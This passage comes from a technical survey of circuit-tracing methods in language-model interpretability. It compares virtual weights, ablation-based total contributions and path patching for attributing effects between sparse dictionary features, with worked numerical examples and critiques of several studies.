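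Attention-direct contributions are less convenient because each route through a head also depends on the attention weight. But for a given head, the inner product between the encoder vector and the decoder vector transformed by the head's matrix is still fixed. Dunefsky and colleagues used this to study how GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a later year. They selected the features in the eleventh MLP layer whose activations varied most across 100 such prompts, then ranked first-layer features by this inner product with them through one attention head. The top-ranked features matched two-digit numbers. Only 100 of the model's more than 50,000 tokens are two-digit numbers, so this is unlikely to be luck.

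Ameisen and colleagues used virtual weights to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers below 100. Suppose a feature adds two direct inputs, one that depends only on the first number and one that depends only on the second. Its pre-activations on 1+4 and 2+3 must then have the same sum as its pre-activations on 1+3 and 2+4. If it is active on both 1+4 and 2+3, it must also be active on at least one of 1+3 and 2+4, so the model needs an intermediate step to produce a feature that responds only to sums of 5.

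The researchers found features that fit this description, such as one for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. They ran all 10,000 problems, kept the features active on at least ten problems, and looked at the virtual weights between these features. Most of the connections made sense. For instance, features for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" and "ends in 7 plus ends in 8" fed features for answers ending in 5.

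### Interference

Virtual weights are much harder to interpret outside such a narrow domain. A CLT has millions of features that share a residual stream with far fewer dimensions, so almost every decoder vector overlaps somewhat with almost every later encoder vector. Two features can therefore have a large virtual weight between them even if no text activates both. Ameisen and colleagues call this interference. When they listed the largest virtual weights of a feature for saying the name of a game, many of the connected features had no clear relation to games.

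To see how common this is, they sampled 1,000 features that were active on addition prompts and appeared in their pruned graphs, spread evenly across the model's 18 layers. They computed the virtual weights of all connections into and out of these features, then checked whether each connected pair was ever active together over about 150 million tokens. Most weights were small, and among the smallest, often fewer than 10% of pairs were ever active together. More surprisingly, a significant share of the largest positive weights, those beyond the 99.9999th percentile, also belonged to pairs that were never active together. The researchers call this only suggestive, because a larger sample of text might contain the rare cases in which those connections matter.

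Large negative weights also rarely connected features that were active together, but this would be true even without interference, because an active source with a strong negative weight keeps its target off.

Interference doesn't affect the case for putting direct contributions on the arrows of a single prompt's graph, because such a graph contains only active features and each edge is part of the input that the target received. The objection applies to the further claim that the same numbers describe the model in general. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) distinguishes an analysis of weights, which covers every channel that the weights permit, from an attribution graph, which covers the channels that one prompt uses. A virtual weight is evidence of what a source would contribute if it were active, but one needs data to find out whether the source and target are ever active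 together.

### Correcting with co-activation

Ameisen and colleagues therefore multiply the virtual weight by a statistic of how the two features behave on real text. For source $i$ and target $j$, the expected residual attribution (ERA) is

$$V_{ij}^{\text{ERA}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}(a_j>0)\,a_i\big]\,V_{ij},$$

where $\mathbf{1}(a_j>0)$ is 1 when the target is active and 0 otherwise. This is the average residual-direct contribution over all tokens, with tokens where the target is off counting as zero. Weak activations of a feature often have little to do with its main meaning, so a second version gives more weight to tokens where the target is strongly active. The target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA) is

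$$V_{ij}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_j a_i]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\,V_{ij}.$$

The table shows an invented example with four tokens. The helper supports the target. The bystander has a large positive weight, but on the one token where it is active, its contribution isn't enough to bring the target over its threshold. The blocker prevents the target from activating on a token where it otherwise would.

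| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Virtual weight | ERA | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | | | |
| Helper | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Bystander | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Blocker | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 | 0 | 0 |

The helper ranks last by virtual weight. Both corrections put it first and remove the bystander, as intended. They also remove the blocker, although it determines whether the target is active on token 4. A source that only weakens the target keeps a negative score, but one that always silences it scores zero, so these scores are less likely to show an inhibitory connection the more effective it is.

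For the game-name feature, sorting by TWERA kept a similar game-name feature and one for ultimate frisbee near the top and filtered out many unrelated ones. But Ameisen and colleagues also found that many pairs with extremely small virtual weights had high TWERA scores. Two features that respond to the same words will often be active together, and enough co-activation can make even a negligible connection look important, so the correction does more than remove interference. *Circuit Insights* (2025) adds that the scores depend on the dataset used to measure co-activation, which removes part of the appeal of a method based on weights.

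One could instead rank connections by how removing them affects the model's performance. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) tries this on a small artificial model that Olah and colleagues had designed to contain interference, with a matrix of 128 × 128 virtual weights. The test keeps the top-ranked weights, sets the rest to zero and measures the model's loss. A ranking learned by training did best. The weights it selected gave a lower loss than the full model, so some of the discarded weights had been increasing the loss. The other methods handled the interference poorly. A learned ranking could in principle keep a blocker, since removing it would raise the loss, but results from a toy model don't show whether this would work with millions of features.

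### Training for few connections

Another approach is to train the features so that most pairs are unconnected. *Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders* tried this on Pythia-70M, using a CLT for the MLPs and SAEs for the attention outputs. Training learns a mask that multiplies each virtual weight by 0 or 1. If the target belongs to an attention SAE, the virtual weight includes the matrices of the heads that the source's output passes through. The strength of a connection is its masked weight. It doesn't depend on the prompt, so two features are either always connected or never connected.

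Each training step has two passes. In the ordinary pass, features read the original model's activations. In the sparsely connected pass, each feature gets input only from the earlier features connected to it and from the stream's initial contents, while the attention patterns and normalization factors still come from the original model. Training penalizes reconstruction errors in both passes, the number of connections, and departures of the sparsely connected pass from the ordinary one.

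Reconstruction improved with the number of connections, but it stayed worse than that of standard SAEs and CLTs even with every connection in place, because errors in early layers corrupt the input to later ones. Many features also went dead during training, meaning they stopped responding to any input. Standard training produced some dead features too, but the sparsely connected pass had more.

Many of the connections that survived were plausible. A feature for biographies, especially their passages on education, received input from similar features, which received input from features for words like "university". Others were odd, such as a strong connection to a feature for two or three of an object, as in "three apples", from one for prefixes like "multi-" and "double-". A feature for capitalized words after "of" still had 169 connections, mostly from features for "of" in different contexts,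 where a single "of" feature would have been enough.

The developer expects clear benefits only below about 20 connections per feature, and doubts that the present version reveals much more than the largest virtual weights of standard SAEs would, though the two were not compared directly. It is therefore still largely unclear whether the approach works, but in principle it has an advantage over TWERA. If masking the connection from an inhibiting feature would make the target active at the wrong time, reconstruction would get worse, so training favors keeping the connection. However, storing a mask for every pair of features takes too much memory for large models. The proposed remedy is to pick about 1,000 candidate connections per feature by how often the features occur together, which could miss inhibitory connections, as TWERA can.

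An earlier method by Farnik and colleagues penalizes the derivatives of later features with respect to earlier ones across a single MLP. It is less strict because the important connections can differ from token to token and the unimportant ones only become small.

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes a more radical option, making the language model itself sparse. After every training step, the researchers set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero, until only about one weight in a thousand remained nonzero in their sparsest models. One of the resulting circuits has 7 nodes and 4 edges. Its nodes are parts of the model itself, so no transcoder is needed to replace them. But an ordinary model may use different circuits for the same task.

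## The case for reporting total contributions

Direct contributions explain where a target's input came from, but someone who plans to change the network usually wants to know how much the change will affect the target. If a developer switches off "Digital" in the acronym example, the pre-activation of "say DAG" falls by 6, although the direct arrow between them is labeled only 2. Supporters of total contributions would label the arrow 6, because that is the full effect of switching "Digital" off.

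*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) states that "a specified intervention calls for a specified estimand", where an estimand is the quantity to be measured. In its example, a score based on association selects and ranks 39 SAE features for a task. Zeroing the top-ranked feature hardly changes the model's probability of "Turkish", while zeroing the 23rd-ranked feature raises it from 0.349 to 0.403. Association therefore predicts the effect of an ablation poorly. But a gradient estimate came close to both results, so the example doesn't show that one has to run the ablation.

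There are two good reasons to measure total contributions by ablation. First, an ablation runs the model's own MLPs and attention heads, so it needs no simplified copy of the network. The researcher needs a sparse dictionary only to define the source feature and read the target. Exact direct contributions between transcoder features, by contrast, require replacing the MLPs with transcoders and freezing the attention patterns. Second, the result includes the network's response to the ablation. Features may cross their thresholds, heads may attend to different positions, and later components may compensate for the loss.

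### Ablate, rerun, record

Kendiukhov (2026), in *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, sets out the procedure in full. The main subject is Geneformer, an 18-layer transformer trained on the gene activity of about 100 million cells. Its input is a list of one cell's genes, so genes take the place of words. For each source feature, the steps are:

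1. Run the model normally and save the residual stream after every layer.
2. Encode the stream at the source's layer with an SAE, set the source's activation to zero and decode. Subtract the ordinary reconstruction from this one, and add the difference to the saved stream.
3. Run the remaining layers from there.
4. Encode both versions of each later layer with that layer's SAE, and subtract every feature's normal activation from its activation in the ablated run.
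5. Repeat this for many cells, keeping a running mean and variance of each difference.

The two reconstructions in step 2 differ only by the source's activation times its decoder vector. The step therefore removes exactly the source's contribution to the stream and doesn't change the part that the SAE can't reconstruct.

Kendiukhov decides which arrows to draw using an effect size called Cohen's *d*, the mean change in a target divided by its standard deviation. An arrow stays in the graph if *d* is above 0.5 or below −0.5 and the change has the same sign in more than 70% of cells. For 120 sources and 200 cells, this left 52,116 arrows. Kendiukhov calls the 80.1% with a negative *d* "inhibitory", which is misleading because a negative *d* here means that the target weakened when the source was removed. Under the sign convention used so far, these are positive contributions, from sources that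 support their targets.

### Thresholds in the model and in the dictionary

The procedure measures each target after its threshold, so it records features that switch on or off, which can make up most of the effect. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, zeroed single features in small Pythia models and looked at the SAE one layer later. These SAEs use a Top-k rule, which keeps only the highest-scoring features (16 of 32,768 in each SAE of the pair that Li studied most closely). Across five public pairs of SAEs, zeroing one feature changed the selection at the next layer in 74 to 89% of cases. When it did, the features that entered or left accounted for 73 to 84% of the squared size of the change.

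A gradient estimate that keeps the original selection misses these jumps. On that closely studied pair, its median error was 74% of the size of the true change. The error fell to 12% when Li added the predicted changes to all the pre-activations and then applied the Top-k rule again. With ReLU SAEs, however, the plain gradient estimate was off by only 7.5%. A ReLU feature that barely crosses its threshold has an activation close to zero, whereas a feature that enters a Top-k selection jumps to the level of the cutoff. How much the ablation improves on the gradient estimate therefore depends on the type of SAE. The ablation takes little time, at least at this range. On a GPU, rerunning the part of the model between the two SAEs took 2.93 milliseconds for 48 interventions, compared with 10.3 milliseconds for Li's corrected gradient method.

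But some of the changes measured by the ablation occur in the dictionary and not in the model. If two features have nearly equal pre-activations on either side of the cutoff, a tiny change in the residual stream can swap them, and the graph then shows one feature disappearing and another appearing. At the median, the features that entered or left represented a change 1.25 to 1.72 times as large as the actual change in the model, and a change in the SAE's error cancelled the excess.

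Li tested whether this matters by putting the predicted activations back into the model, on sentences where it has to choose between a singular and a plural verb. Predictions with a fresh selection were more accurate about features but less accurate about the effect on the verb. Their average error was 0.285 logits (the units in which the model scores tokens), against 0.146 with the original selection and 0.237 for predicting no change. This is one task on one pair of SAEs, and the test held the SAE's error at its normal value, so nothing cancelled the excess. Still, the result weakens the argument from thresholds, because a total contribution to a pre-activation includes every threshold that the computation passes through except the last, which belongs to the SAE.

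### Early graphs of GPT-2 small

*Causal Graphs of GPT-2-Small's Residual Stream*, an early attempt to draw such graphs for a language model, places an SAE on the residual stream at every layer. For one prompt, it zeroes each feature in turn, records the effects on the next layer's features, and keeps the largest effects that link up into paths. Every arrow in the graphs therefore spans a single layer.

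For the prompt "Copyright (C", which GPT-2 small continues with a closing parenthesis 82.3% of the time, the method produced four graphs. One seemed to be about being inside parentheses, two about words beginning with C, and one about acronyms. To check these readings, the author removed all of a graph's features at once on a new prompt that fitted the graph's apparent meaning, then removed a control path with the same number of features in the same layers.

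| Graph | Top next token on the new prompt | Drop without the graph's features | Drop without the control features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parentheses | ")", 42.2% | 42.2 points | 3.0 points |
| C-words, first graph | "NET", 14.9% | 14.9 points | 14.8 points |
| C-words, second graph | "NET", 14.9% | 14.9 points | 14.9 points |
| Acronyms | "DI", 99.9% | 80.7 points | 1.5 points |

The parenthesis and acronym graphs passed convincingly. The two C-word graphs didn't, because removing arbitrary features from the same layers did just as much damage to the top token. All of the graphs failed a stronger test, in which keeping only a graph's features and removing every other feature made the model's output meaningless. The largest total contributions can therefore identify features that a behavior needs, even when those features are far from enough to produce it.

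### Every feature in one layer

*Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (Kendiukhov, 2026) applied the procedure to all 4,065 features in layer 5 of Geneformer that were active often enough to measure. It recorded their effects on features in layers 6, 11 and 17 over 20 cells, with the same thresholds as before. The run took 17.7 hours on a laptop and retained 1,393,850 arrows, about 343 per source. The number of arrows fell with distance, from 694,646 at layer 6 to 443,381 at layer 11 and 255,823 at layer 17. Only eight sources had no arrows, and one had 2,138.

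Tracing every feature captures ones that a study starting with interesting, well-understood features would leave out. Of the 20 features with the most arrows, eight had no known biological meaning.

It is less clear how many of the arrows are real. If removing a source were equally likely to raise or lower a target in each cell, the change would still have the same sign in at least 15 of 20 cells about 4% of the time. Kendiukhov kept arrows for about 2.5% of the 56 million pairs tested. The threshold on effect size removes some accidental arrows, but chance could still account for a considerable share. Kendiukhov acknowledges that 20 cells give little statistical power, and in the earlier paper calls the thresholds "somewhat arbitrary".

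That earlier paper's check on its own arrows doesn't help much either. Between 91 and 95% of the targets found by ablation were also targets in a graph of which features tend to be active together, and Kendiukhov takes this to validate both methods. But the co-activation graph included 89 to 95% of all the features in those layers, so a random set of targets would have overlapped with it about as much.

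### Arrows that repeat other arrows

Even with perfect measurements, it is hard to tell from a graph of total contributions which features connect directly. If feature A directly affects only B, and B affects C, removing A also changes C, so the graph has an arrow from A to C as well. A chain of ten features has nine direct links, but its graph of total contributions can have 45 arrows.

The largest Geneformer graphs must contain many such arrows, with no way to tell them from the rest. In one example, a DNA-damage feature in layer 0 affects another DNA-damage feature in layer 5 (*d* = −3.84), which affects a cell-division feature in layer 17 (*d* = −2.66). The graph also has an arrow from the layer-0 feature to the layer-17 feature (*d* = −2.30). Kendiukhov calls it a "skip connection" that bypasses the intermediate layer. That doesn't follow from the experiment, because the layer-5 feature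 could change when the layer-0 feature was removed, and the whole effect on layer 17 may have passed through it. Testing this would require repeating the ablation with the layer-5 feature held at its normal value.

In a linear network one could calculate the answer instead. If $T$ is the matrix of total effects per unit of each source, the formula for summing paths can be turned around to give the direct effects:

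$$W = I - (I+T)^{-1}.$$

With one intermediate, the direct contribution is the total minus the mediated part. In the acronym example, removing "say D" lowers "say DAG" by 5, and removing "Digital" takes away 80% of "say D". The mediated part is therefore 80% of 5, or 4, and the direct contribution is 6 − 4 = 2. For a whole graph, the calculation requires the total effects of every intermediate, including the small effects that a threshold on arrows discards. It also requires actual effects rather than values of *d*, and it fails when intermediates switch on or off partway through a removal.

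A missing arrow doesn't reliably show that two features are unconnected, either. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, gives the example of a hiker who sees a boulder rolling towards him, ducks and survives. He ducked because of the boulder and survived because he ducked, but he would also have survived without the boulder. A total-effect graph would have arrows from the boulder to the ducking and from the ducking to the survival, but none from the boulder to the survival, because the danger and the escape cancel out. Mueller expects such failures of transitivity to be the norm in neural networks, except where the first feature can affect the third only through the second.

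### A circuit that ends in a feature

The same problem affects researchers who look only for features that change the model's output. Marks and colleagues found a circuit that Pythia-70M uses to continue numbered lists, for example by writing "4" after items 1 to 3. One node in the circuit was an attention feature in layer 3 that promotes the next item in a sequence. No arrows led into this node, so the circuit didn't show how the model computes the feature.

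Mueller reran the method with this feature's activation as the end point instead of the model's output. The new circuit has features for particular numbers in layer 0, for lists of numbers in layer 1 and for increasing sequences in layer 2. A parallel route begins with features for commas, which feed features for commas inside number lists. The original circuit lacked much of this. The new circuit also has features for numbers inside citations, which may reflect the texts in the dataset more than how the model counts.

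These scores are estimates of total contributions. Ablating each of the almost 600,000 features would have taken a separate run, so Mueller found the circuit with a gradient method that averages slopes between each feature's normal value and zero. The choice of end point can matter as much as the choice between direct and total contributions, because a feature may have a large total contribution to another feature and hardly any to the output.

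### Causes that back each other up

Mueller mainly objects to ablating one thing at a time. For example, Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and both rocks hit it at once and break it. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so neither throw counts as a cause if the test is whether the bottle would have survived without that throw.

When two features have overlapping effects on a third, their total contributions can add up to less than their joint effect. Suppose that A₁ or A₂ alone would raise B to 9, and that the two together raise it to 10 because B's response levels off. Removing either one lowers B by 1, while removing both lowers it by 10. The total contributions add up to only 2, and a graph that omits small arrows may show neither source. The opposite happens when a target needs two inputs to cross its threshold, because each input's total contribution is then the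 whole activation.

The 1 on each arrow is a correct prediction, since B falls by only 1 when A₁ is removed, but it is a very poor explanation of why B is at 10. Direct contributions don't have this problem if A₁ and A₂ write straight into B's pre-activation, because the pre-activation is a sum and can't saturate. They have it only if something between the sources and the target saturates, such as an attention pattern.

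In another version of the problem, which philosophers call preemption, A₂ does nothing while A₁ is active and takes over when A₁ is gone. Researchers have found attention heads that act as backups in this way. Mueller writes that ablation would find A₁ and miss A₂. But ablation would find A₁ only if the backup is partial, because with a perfect backup, removing A₁ would have no net effect.

It is still uncertain how common this is. Mueller points out that nobody had yet shown simultaneous causes of the Suzy-and-Billy kind in a large language model. He adds that several causes of one effect usually add up, so each has a measurable effect by itself. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a search for backups in four models. After finding the circuit that handles whether a noun refers to something alive, the researchers deleted all its connections and searched again in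 what was left. They found no second circuit that came close to reproducing the behavior. This counts against a compact spare circuit for that concept, but the search could have missed a backup spread thinly over many connections.

### Removing features together

The obvious reply to Mueller is to ablate features in combination, but testing every combination is slow. The 4,065 features in layer 5 of Geneformer form about 8.3 million pairs, which would take about four years to test at the speed of the original study. Mueller suggests a greedy search, which adds one component at a time to the set being removed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) starts from a component that researchers have already removed and looks for others whose ablation now has a larger effect than before. This suits preemption well, because a backup becomes important only after the first component fails, but it helps less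 if neither cause stood out initially.

Kendiukhov tested eight sets of three Geneformer features, one each from layers 0, 5 and 11. Seven sets came from a single biological process. On average, removing two features together had 0.74 times the sum of their separate effects, and removing all three had 0.59 times the sum. Kendiukhov concludes that the model is massively redundant.

There are two simpler explanations. If the layer-0 feature acts partly through the layer-5 feature, the separate effects count the shared part twice, so the joint effect will be smaller than their sum even without redundancy. The result may also come from the measure, because the ratios compare values of *d*, which don't add up even if the effects do. If two sources have equal effects that vary independently from cell to cell, removing both doubles the mean change but multiplies its standard deviation by only √2,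 so *d* grows by a factor of √2 and the ratio is 0.71. For three sources it is 0.58. These figures assume that Kendiukhov divided by the standard deviation of the change, as the description of the procedure suggests. If so, the results look much like what fully additive effects would give.

### Choosing a different baseline

Researchers can also look for hidden causes by activating features instead of ablating them. If A₁ and A₂ are both off, turning on A₁ raises B to 9, which reveals the contribution that ablation missed. Mueller recommends both ablating a feature where it is active and injecting it where it isn't.

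Neither corrupting components nor restoring them is enough alone. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), drawing on Heimersheim and Nanda, explains that when every component of a circuit is necessary, corrupting them one at a time finds them all, while restoring them one at a time finds only the output. When any one component is sufficient, restoring finds them all and corrupting finds only the output. According to *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025), most methods for finding circuits only corrupt, so they are prone to miss the causes that worry Mueller.

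The size of a total contribution also depends on what replaces the source's activation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) lists the average, the value on another input, and the constant that least harms the model's performance as alternatives to zero. Even when the replacement is zero, a sparse feature's usual value, the effect of removing a feature is a poor guide to the effect of weakening it if thresholds lie on the way. In Li's experiments, reducing a feature by a tenth changed the next layer's selection in 19 to 25% of cases, compared with 74 to 89% for removal.

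For one pair of features in the GPT-2 graphs, multiplying a layer-3 feature by a range of factors produced a response in a layer-4 feature that was almost a straight line with a single jump. For that pair, removing half of the layer-3 feature would have about half the effect of removing all of it, as long as the change stayed on the same side of the jump.

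## The case for measuring chosen paths

In the acronym example, subtracting the direct contribution of "Digital" to "say DAG" from the total gives the effect that passes through "say D", 6 − 2 = 4. This works only because the example has a single intermediate feature. With hundreds of features between source and target, the same subtraction gives the combined effect of all the paths through them.

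The third position is that researchers can't answer most questions with either the direct or the total contribution, so they should name the paths they care about and measure those. In the most general version, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues treat a claim about where in a network a behavior happens as a claim that certain paths carry it and the others don't. They test the claim by changing what the other paths carry and measuring how much the output changes.

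Measuring a named path through the query or key of a particular attention head can also isolate a source's effect on where that head attends. Attribution graphs leave this effect out, and ablations combine it with the source's other effects.

### Path patching for two features

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trace path patching to Wang and colleagues, who used it on attention heads in 2022. A version for features takes four runs. The numbers below come from the earlier example with A, M and T. In that example, T's pre-activation is normally 1.8, of which 1.0 comes directly from A and 0.8 from M, whose activation is 2.

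1. Run the model normally and save the value of every feature.
2. Run it again with all intermediate features held at their saved values. Subtract A's output (its activation times its decoder vector) from the residual stream, but only from the copy that T reads. T falls to 0.8, so the direct contribution is 1.0.
3. Set A to zero and let everything after it respond. Save the new values of the intermediates. M is now 0 and so is T, so the total contribution is 1.8.
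4. Run the model once more with A's direct output to T in place and the intermediates at their values from step 3. T is at 1.0, so the mediated contribution is 0.8.

If A is at an earlier token than T, the researcher has to decide whether to let attention patterns change in step 2. Holding them fixed gives the direct contribution that attribution graphs show.

The researcher must make a similar decision about the dictionary's errors. If they are allowed to change in step 2, some of the effect that looks direct passes through an MLP in a form that no feature captured. If the researcher holds them fixed throughout, that part of the effect is missing from all the results.

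A researcher can measure the route through one intermediate feature, M, by changing only M in step 4 and leaving the rest at their normal values. This measures every path on which M is the last feature before T, because changes in other intermediates may have contributed to M's change in step 3. To isolate the path from A to M to T, the researcher also has to hold the other intermediates fixed in step 3.

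### A separate copy for each path

Suppose M also feeds another intermediate, N, with a weight of 1, and N feeds T with a weight of 0.5. N then has a value of 2 and adds 1.0 to T, raising it to 2.8. Measuring the path from A through M and N to T requires two different values of M at once. N must receive 0, the value M takes without A, while T still receives M's normal value of 2.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues solve this by copying. They rewrite the network so that a component with several readers appears once for each reader. Their simplest example is a network with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, that each add their output to a residual stream. Its output is $f_1(f_0(x)+x)+f_0(x)+x$. The input appears four times, once for each path through the network, so they treat the four appearances as separate inputs:

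$$f_1\big(f_0(x_3)+x_2\big)+f_0(x_1)+x_0.$$

If all four inputs are the same, this is the original network. Changing $x_3$ alone shows whether the second layer uses the first layer's output. In the feature example, M gets two copies. Setting the copy that N reads to 0 lowers T by 1.0, and setting the copy that T reads to 0 lowers it by 0.8. The direct path contributes another 1.0, so the three paths add up to the total contribution of 2.8. They add up because each path reaches T's pre-activation through a different last link, unlike the paths to U in the earlier example.

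Pearl defined the same quantity for causal models in general and called it the path-specific effect. The chosen paths carry the changed value, and every other path carries the reference value. The natural direct effect is the special case where the only chosen path is the direct link. In Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' tests, the paths that carry the changed value are those that should *not* matter under the hypothesis, so the output should hardly move if the hypothesis is good.

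Each additional layer doubles the number of paths, and dividing the layers into features makes that number far larger. Measuring every path separately is therefore impractical, but one set of paths can still be tested because all the paths outside the set can receive the same replacement input.

### Testing a textbook circuit

The best evidence for measuring chosen paths comes from an experiment on attention heads. After "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", GPT-2 assigns high probability to "athan". This behavior is known as induction, and the usual explanation involves two heads. At the first "athan", a head in an early layer attends to the previous token and records that it was "N". At the second "N", a later head (the induction head) attends to the position with that record and copies "athan" from it.

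Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested this account on a model with two layers of eight attention heads and no MLPs, using 100,000 text excerpts. Two heads in the second layer performed induction. The researchers' first hypothesis included only the paths in this account. Under this hypothesis, the induction heads' queries and values depended only on the token at their own position, and their keys depended only on the head that looks at the previous token. The researchers gave all other paths into the two heads input from an unrelated text.

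On their scale, 100% means the model's loss was unchanged on every token, and 0% means the hypothesis did no better than cutting off both heads completely. The usual explanation scored 28.2%.

The researchers then added paths in three rounds. They first included paths through some first-layer heads that attend partly to their own position and pass on information about the token there, which raised the score to 48.6%. Letting the heads match up to three recent tokens raised it to 55.2%. They then looked at tokens on which the patched model did worse than the original, and concluded that one of the two heads also repeats words merely because they have appeared before. Adding paths for this behavior raised the score to 73.5%.

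The textbook circuit had the right heads but left most of their effect unexplained. Ablating the two heads would have shown that they matter, but not which inputs they use. However, the model was tiny, and its components were heads rather than learned features. The experiment shows what the method can do in principle for learned features, but a comparable test on them would need far more candidate paths.

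A high score also doesn't mean the list of paths is complete. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of a behavior that identical components decide by majority vote. A hypothesis that includes a bare majority of these components gets a perfect score, because the rest can't change the result. A circuit can therefore pass the test even if it leaves out the backups that worry Mueller.

The result also depends on what the changed paths carry. Given the prompt "The organization estimates that 50-" (or the same with another number), GPT-2 small predicts a second number with a probability of 88.1%. When the researchers corrupted the number with random noise and passed the result through one head, the probability fell to 82.5%. When they instead passed on the head's output for a different number, it was 88.0%. They suggest that the head detects that a number is present but not which one.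 Likewise, if a feature is equally active on two prompts, patching it from one to the other has no effect, even if setting it to zero would.

### Gradient scores for single links

Marks and colleagues use derivatives to score links between SAE features. Most of these links need no correction, because nothing lies between their ends. But a feature in the residual stream can affect a residual-stream feature one layer later both directly and through the attention and MLP features in between. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute derivatives in a network, gives the combined effect. To find the direct part, they subtract the effect through each intermediate. With $y$ for the output score of interest and $\Delta a_s$ for the change in the source, the score of the link from $s$ to $t$ is

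$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_t}\left(\frac{\partial a_t}{\partial a_s}-\sum_m\frac{\partial a_t}{\partial a_m}\frac{\partial a_m}{\partial a_s}\right)\Delta a_s.$$

In the example with only A, M and T, the full derivative of T with respect to A is 1.1. The path through M accounts for 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6 of this. Subtracting 0.6 leaves 0.5, the weight of the direct link. Multiplying that weight by A's activation of 2 gives a direct contribution of 1.0.

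The subtraction is correct only if the intermediates don't affect each other. In the example with N, the full derivative is 1.85. M's full derivative on T is now 0.9, because it includes the route through N, so the product through M is 1.35. The product through N is 0.75. Subtracting both leaves −0.25 instead of 0.5, because the path through both M and N is subtracted twice. Marks and colleagues avoid this in Pythia-70M, where attention and MLP work in parallel within a layer and neither receives the other's output. In most transformers the MLP receives the attention output, so the subtraction would have to use the direct weights from the intermediates to the target, 0.4 and 0.5, instead of the full derivatives.

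Like other gradient scores, these are also weak at thresholds. Marks and colleagues compared their estimates with real interventions on 30 inputs. The plain gradient was usually accurate for features and errors, but it underestimated some effects, especially in the first MLP and the early residual stream. Averaging gradients between the normal and patched values considerably improved the estimates. However, the comparison covered only nodes, and the formula for links uses the plain gradient.

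Kramár and colleagues start from an intervention instead. They change the source while holding all components between it and the receiver at their normal values, so only the direct change reaches the receiver. They then insert the receiver's new value into an otherwise normal run and record how much the model's loss changes.

Doing this for every link would take far too many runs, so the paper also derives a gradient version. For each source, one vector describes how the change alters the residual stream. For each receiver, another describes how a change in the stream would affect the loss through that receiver. The score of a link is the inner product of the two vectors. The vectors take little compute, but the number of inner products grows with the square of the number of nodes. In a model with 2.8 billion parameters, the inner products take more compute than the vectors, even if each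 MLP layer counts as a single node.

They recommend calculating the receiver's own nonlinearity exactly, as with attention patterns. For links, they leave out their correction for canceling effects, since separate links already keep such effects apart. Their experiments measured the effects of whole components, so the accuracy of the link scores is less clear.

Both groups measure the effect at the model's output, so even a strong link scores close to zero if the receiving feature hardly affects the output. To study how one feature affects another, one can measure the effect at the receiving feature instead. In the formula of Marks and colleagues, this means dropping the first factor.

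### Removing weak features during the backward pass

Gradient methods usually score every feature and then discard those below a threshold, so the remaining scores may include effects that pass through discarded features. In the A, M, T example, gradient times activation gives A a score of 2.2 and M a score of 0.8. A threshold of 0.9 removes M but leaves A's score at 2.2, even though 1.2 of that reaches T only through M.

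Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, propose removing features during the backward pass instead, a method they call hierarchical attribution. The pass starts at the target and does not continue through any feature whose score is below the threshold, so earlier features get no credit for acting through that feature. Every score then counts only the paths that remain in the graph, and A's score in the example becomes 1.0.

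A test of hierarchical attribution used GPT-2 small, with transcoders in place of the MLPs and SAEs on the embeddings and attention outputs. The model had to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bag to". On 20 such prompts and across 30 thresholds, hierarchical attribution consistently recovered more of the answer's logit than ordinary pruning with the same number of nodes.

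The recovered amount is the sum of the scores of the nodes where the graph begins, so no one has to run the reduced model. Ge and colleagues see this as an advantage, because backup components can't distort the result. But the test therefore doesn't show what the model would do if the discarded features were absent. They also remove the dictionary errors at the start and hold attention patterns fixed, although they analyze the attention scores of important heads separately. Many weak features could matter together even if each falls below the threshold.

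The pruning rule as written removes any feature whose score is below the threshold, so a positive threshold removes every feature that inhibits the target. In the researchers' own study of brackets, this would have removed an important feature. They studied a feature in the second attention layer that responds to text inside square brackets, and measured the share of its activation that came from an earlier feature for opening brackets. In the text "0 0 [1 1 1 [2] 3] 4", the share was 104.1% on the 1s and 102.6% on the 2, but 314.2% on the 3. The share can exceed 100% because other features subtract from the target, and after the inner bracket closes, a feature for closing brackets subtracts a great deal. The researchers found this closing-bracket feature, which their rule would have pruned, by inspecting direct contributions one by one.

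They also split these contributions by attention head. On average, 83.8% of the opening-bracket feature's contribution came through a single head. Splitting by head is a useful compromise between a direct contribution and a full list of paths, because it identifies the route without adding another feature.

### Isolating whole paths

A score for a link usually covers more than one path. In the example with N, if a researcher changes only what A sends to M and lets the rest of the network respond, T falls by 1.8, because M reaches T both directly and through N. Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025) measure one complete path at a time, from input to output, in *IPE* ("isolating path effects").

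They pass a change from node to node. If removing the first node changes the input of the next node, $b$, by $\Delta_a$, then $b$ changes its own output by

$$\Delta_b = f_b(x_b+\Delta_a)-f_b(x_b),$$

where $x_b$ is its normal input. They pass $\Delta_b$ only to the next node on the path and repeat the calculation until they reach the output. For the path from A through M to T, M's input falls by 3, its output falls by 2 and T falls by 0.8. This is the effect that copying gives, but the calculation reruns only the nodes on the path. It also recomputes each nonlinearity exactly, which is why the answer is 0.8 and not the gradient's 1.2.

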